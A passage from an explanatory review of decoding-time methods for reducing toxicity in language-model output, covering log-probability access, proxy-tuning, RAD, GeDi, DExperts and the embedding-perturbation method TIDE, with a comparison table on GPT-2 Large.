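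A guide probably helps less when the base model follows instructions well, which would explain why Shao and colleagues' guide had almost no effect on their larger rewriter. The instruction-tuned models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the chat models of late 2026, so steering may improve a current model less than it improved them.

### Access to log-probabilities, and a method that needs none

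Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probability for every token, so they can use any of these methods if the guide fits the model's tokenizer. With a commercial model, the options depend on how many log-probabilities the provider returns. Krause and colleagues had 100 per token for GPT-3, while Liu and colleagues had only five for GPT-3.5 in 2024. Proxy-tuning still improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events, but a guide can't help if all five candidate tokens are unsuitable.

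RAD worked well with 20 candidates and FUDGE used 200, which gives some idea of how many are enough. The provider must also let the user submit a partly written answer for the model to continue, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

Saglam and Kalogerias avoid log-probabilities altogether by changing the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Their method, TIDE, works in rounds:

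1. The model continues the prompt, and a toxicity classifier scores the result.
2. TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, has the model write a continuation for each changed version, and scores those too.
3. It averages the random changes, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the toxicity score. This gives an estimate of the direction in which toxicity rises.
4. It moves the embeddings a short way in the opposite direction, keeping them close to the original prompt.

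TIDE stops once the score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds. With N random changes U₁ to U_N of size μ, the estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ

where X stands for the embeddings and Φ for the toxicity of the resulting continuation. No gradients or log-probabilities are necessary, and there is no guide to train.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on four models that had no safety training, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also reran older methods on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 difficult prompts and generating three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1.

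| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.53 |

GeDi did much better than DExperts here, the reverse of the 2021 result. The low temperature may explain this, because DExperts cuts the base model's list of tokens before steering and GeDi cuts it afterwards. At a temperature of 0.1, the cut may often leave DExperts with only one token, which fits its almost unchanged perplexity. GeDi can still switch to another word. RAD's output was less toxic than GeDi's at a similar perplexity.

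TIDE keeps going until the Perspective API scores a continuation below 0.5, and the test counts continuations that the same API scores above 0.5, which makes its figure of 0.3% less remarkable. TIDE also did well when a different classifier graded its text, so it wasn't only exploiting the API's mistakes. But with 16 random changes per round, the number used for Llama 3.1, three rounds require scoring about 50 continuations. It would be useful to compare TIDE with generating 50 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keeping the least toxic one. TIDE takes up to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD, and it will need another classifier once the Perspective API closes.

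TIDE also doesn't solve the problem of access to commercial models. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into words, they always got the original prompt. The changes are too small to turn one word into another, so a user can't type the improved prompt into a service that accepts only text. TIDE works only where the user can feed embeddings to the model. Users who can do this because they run the model themselves can usually read its log-probabilities too.
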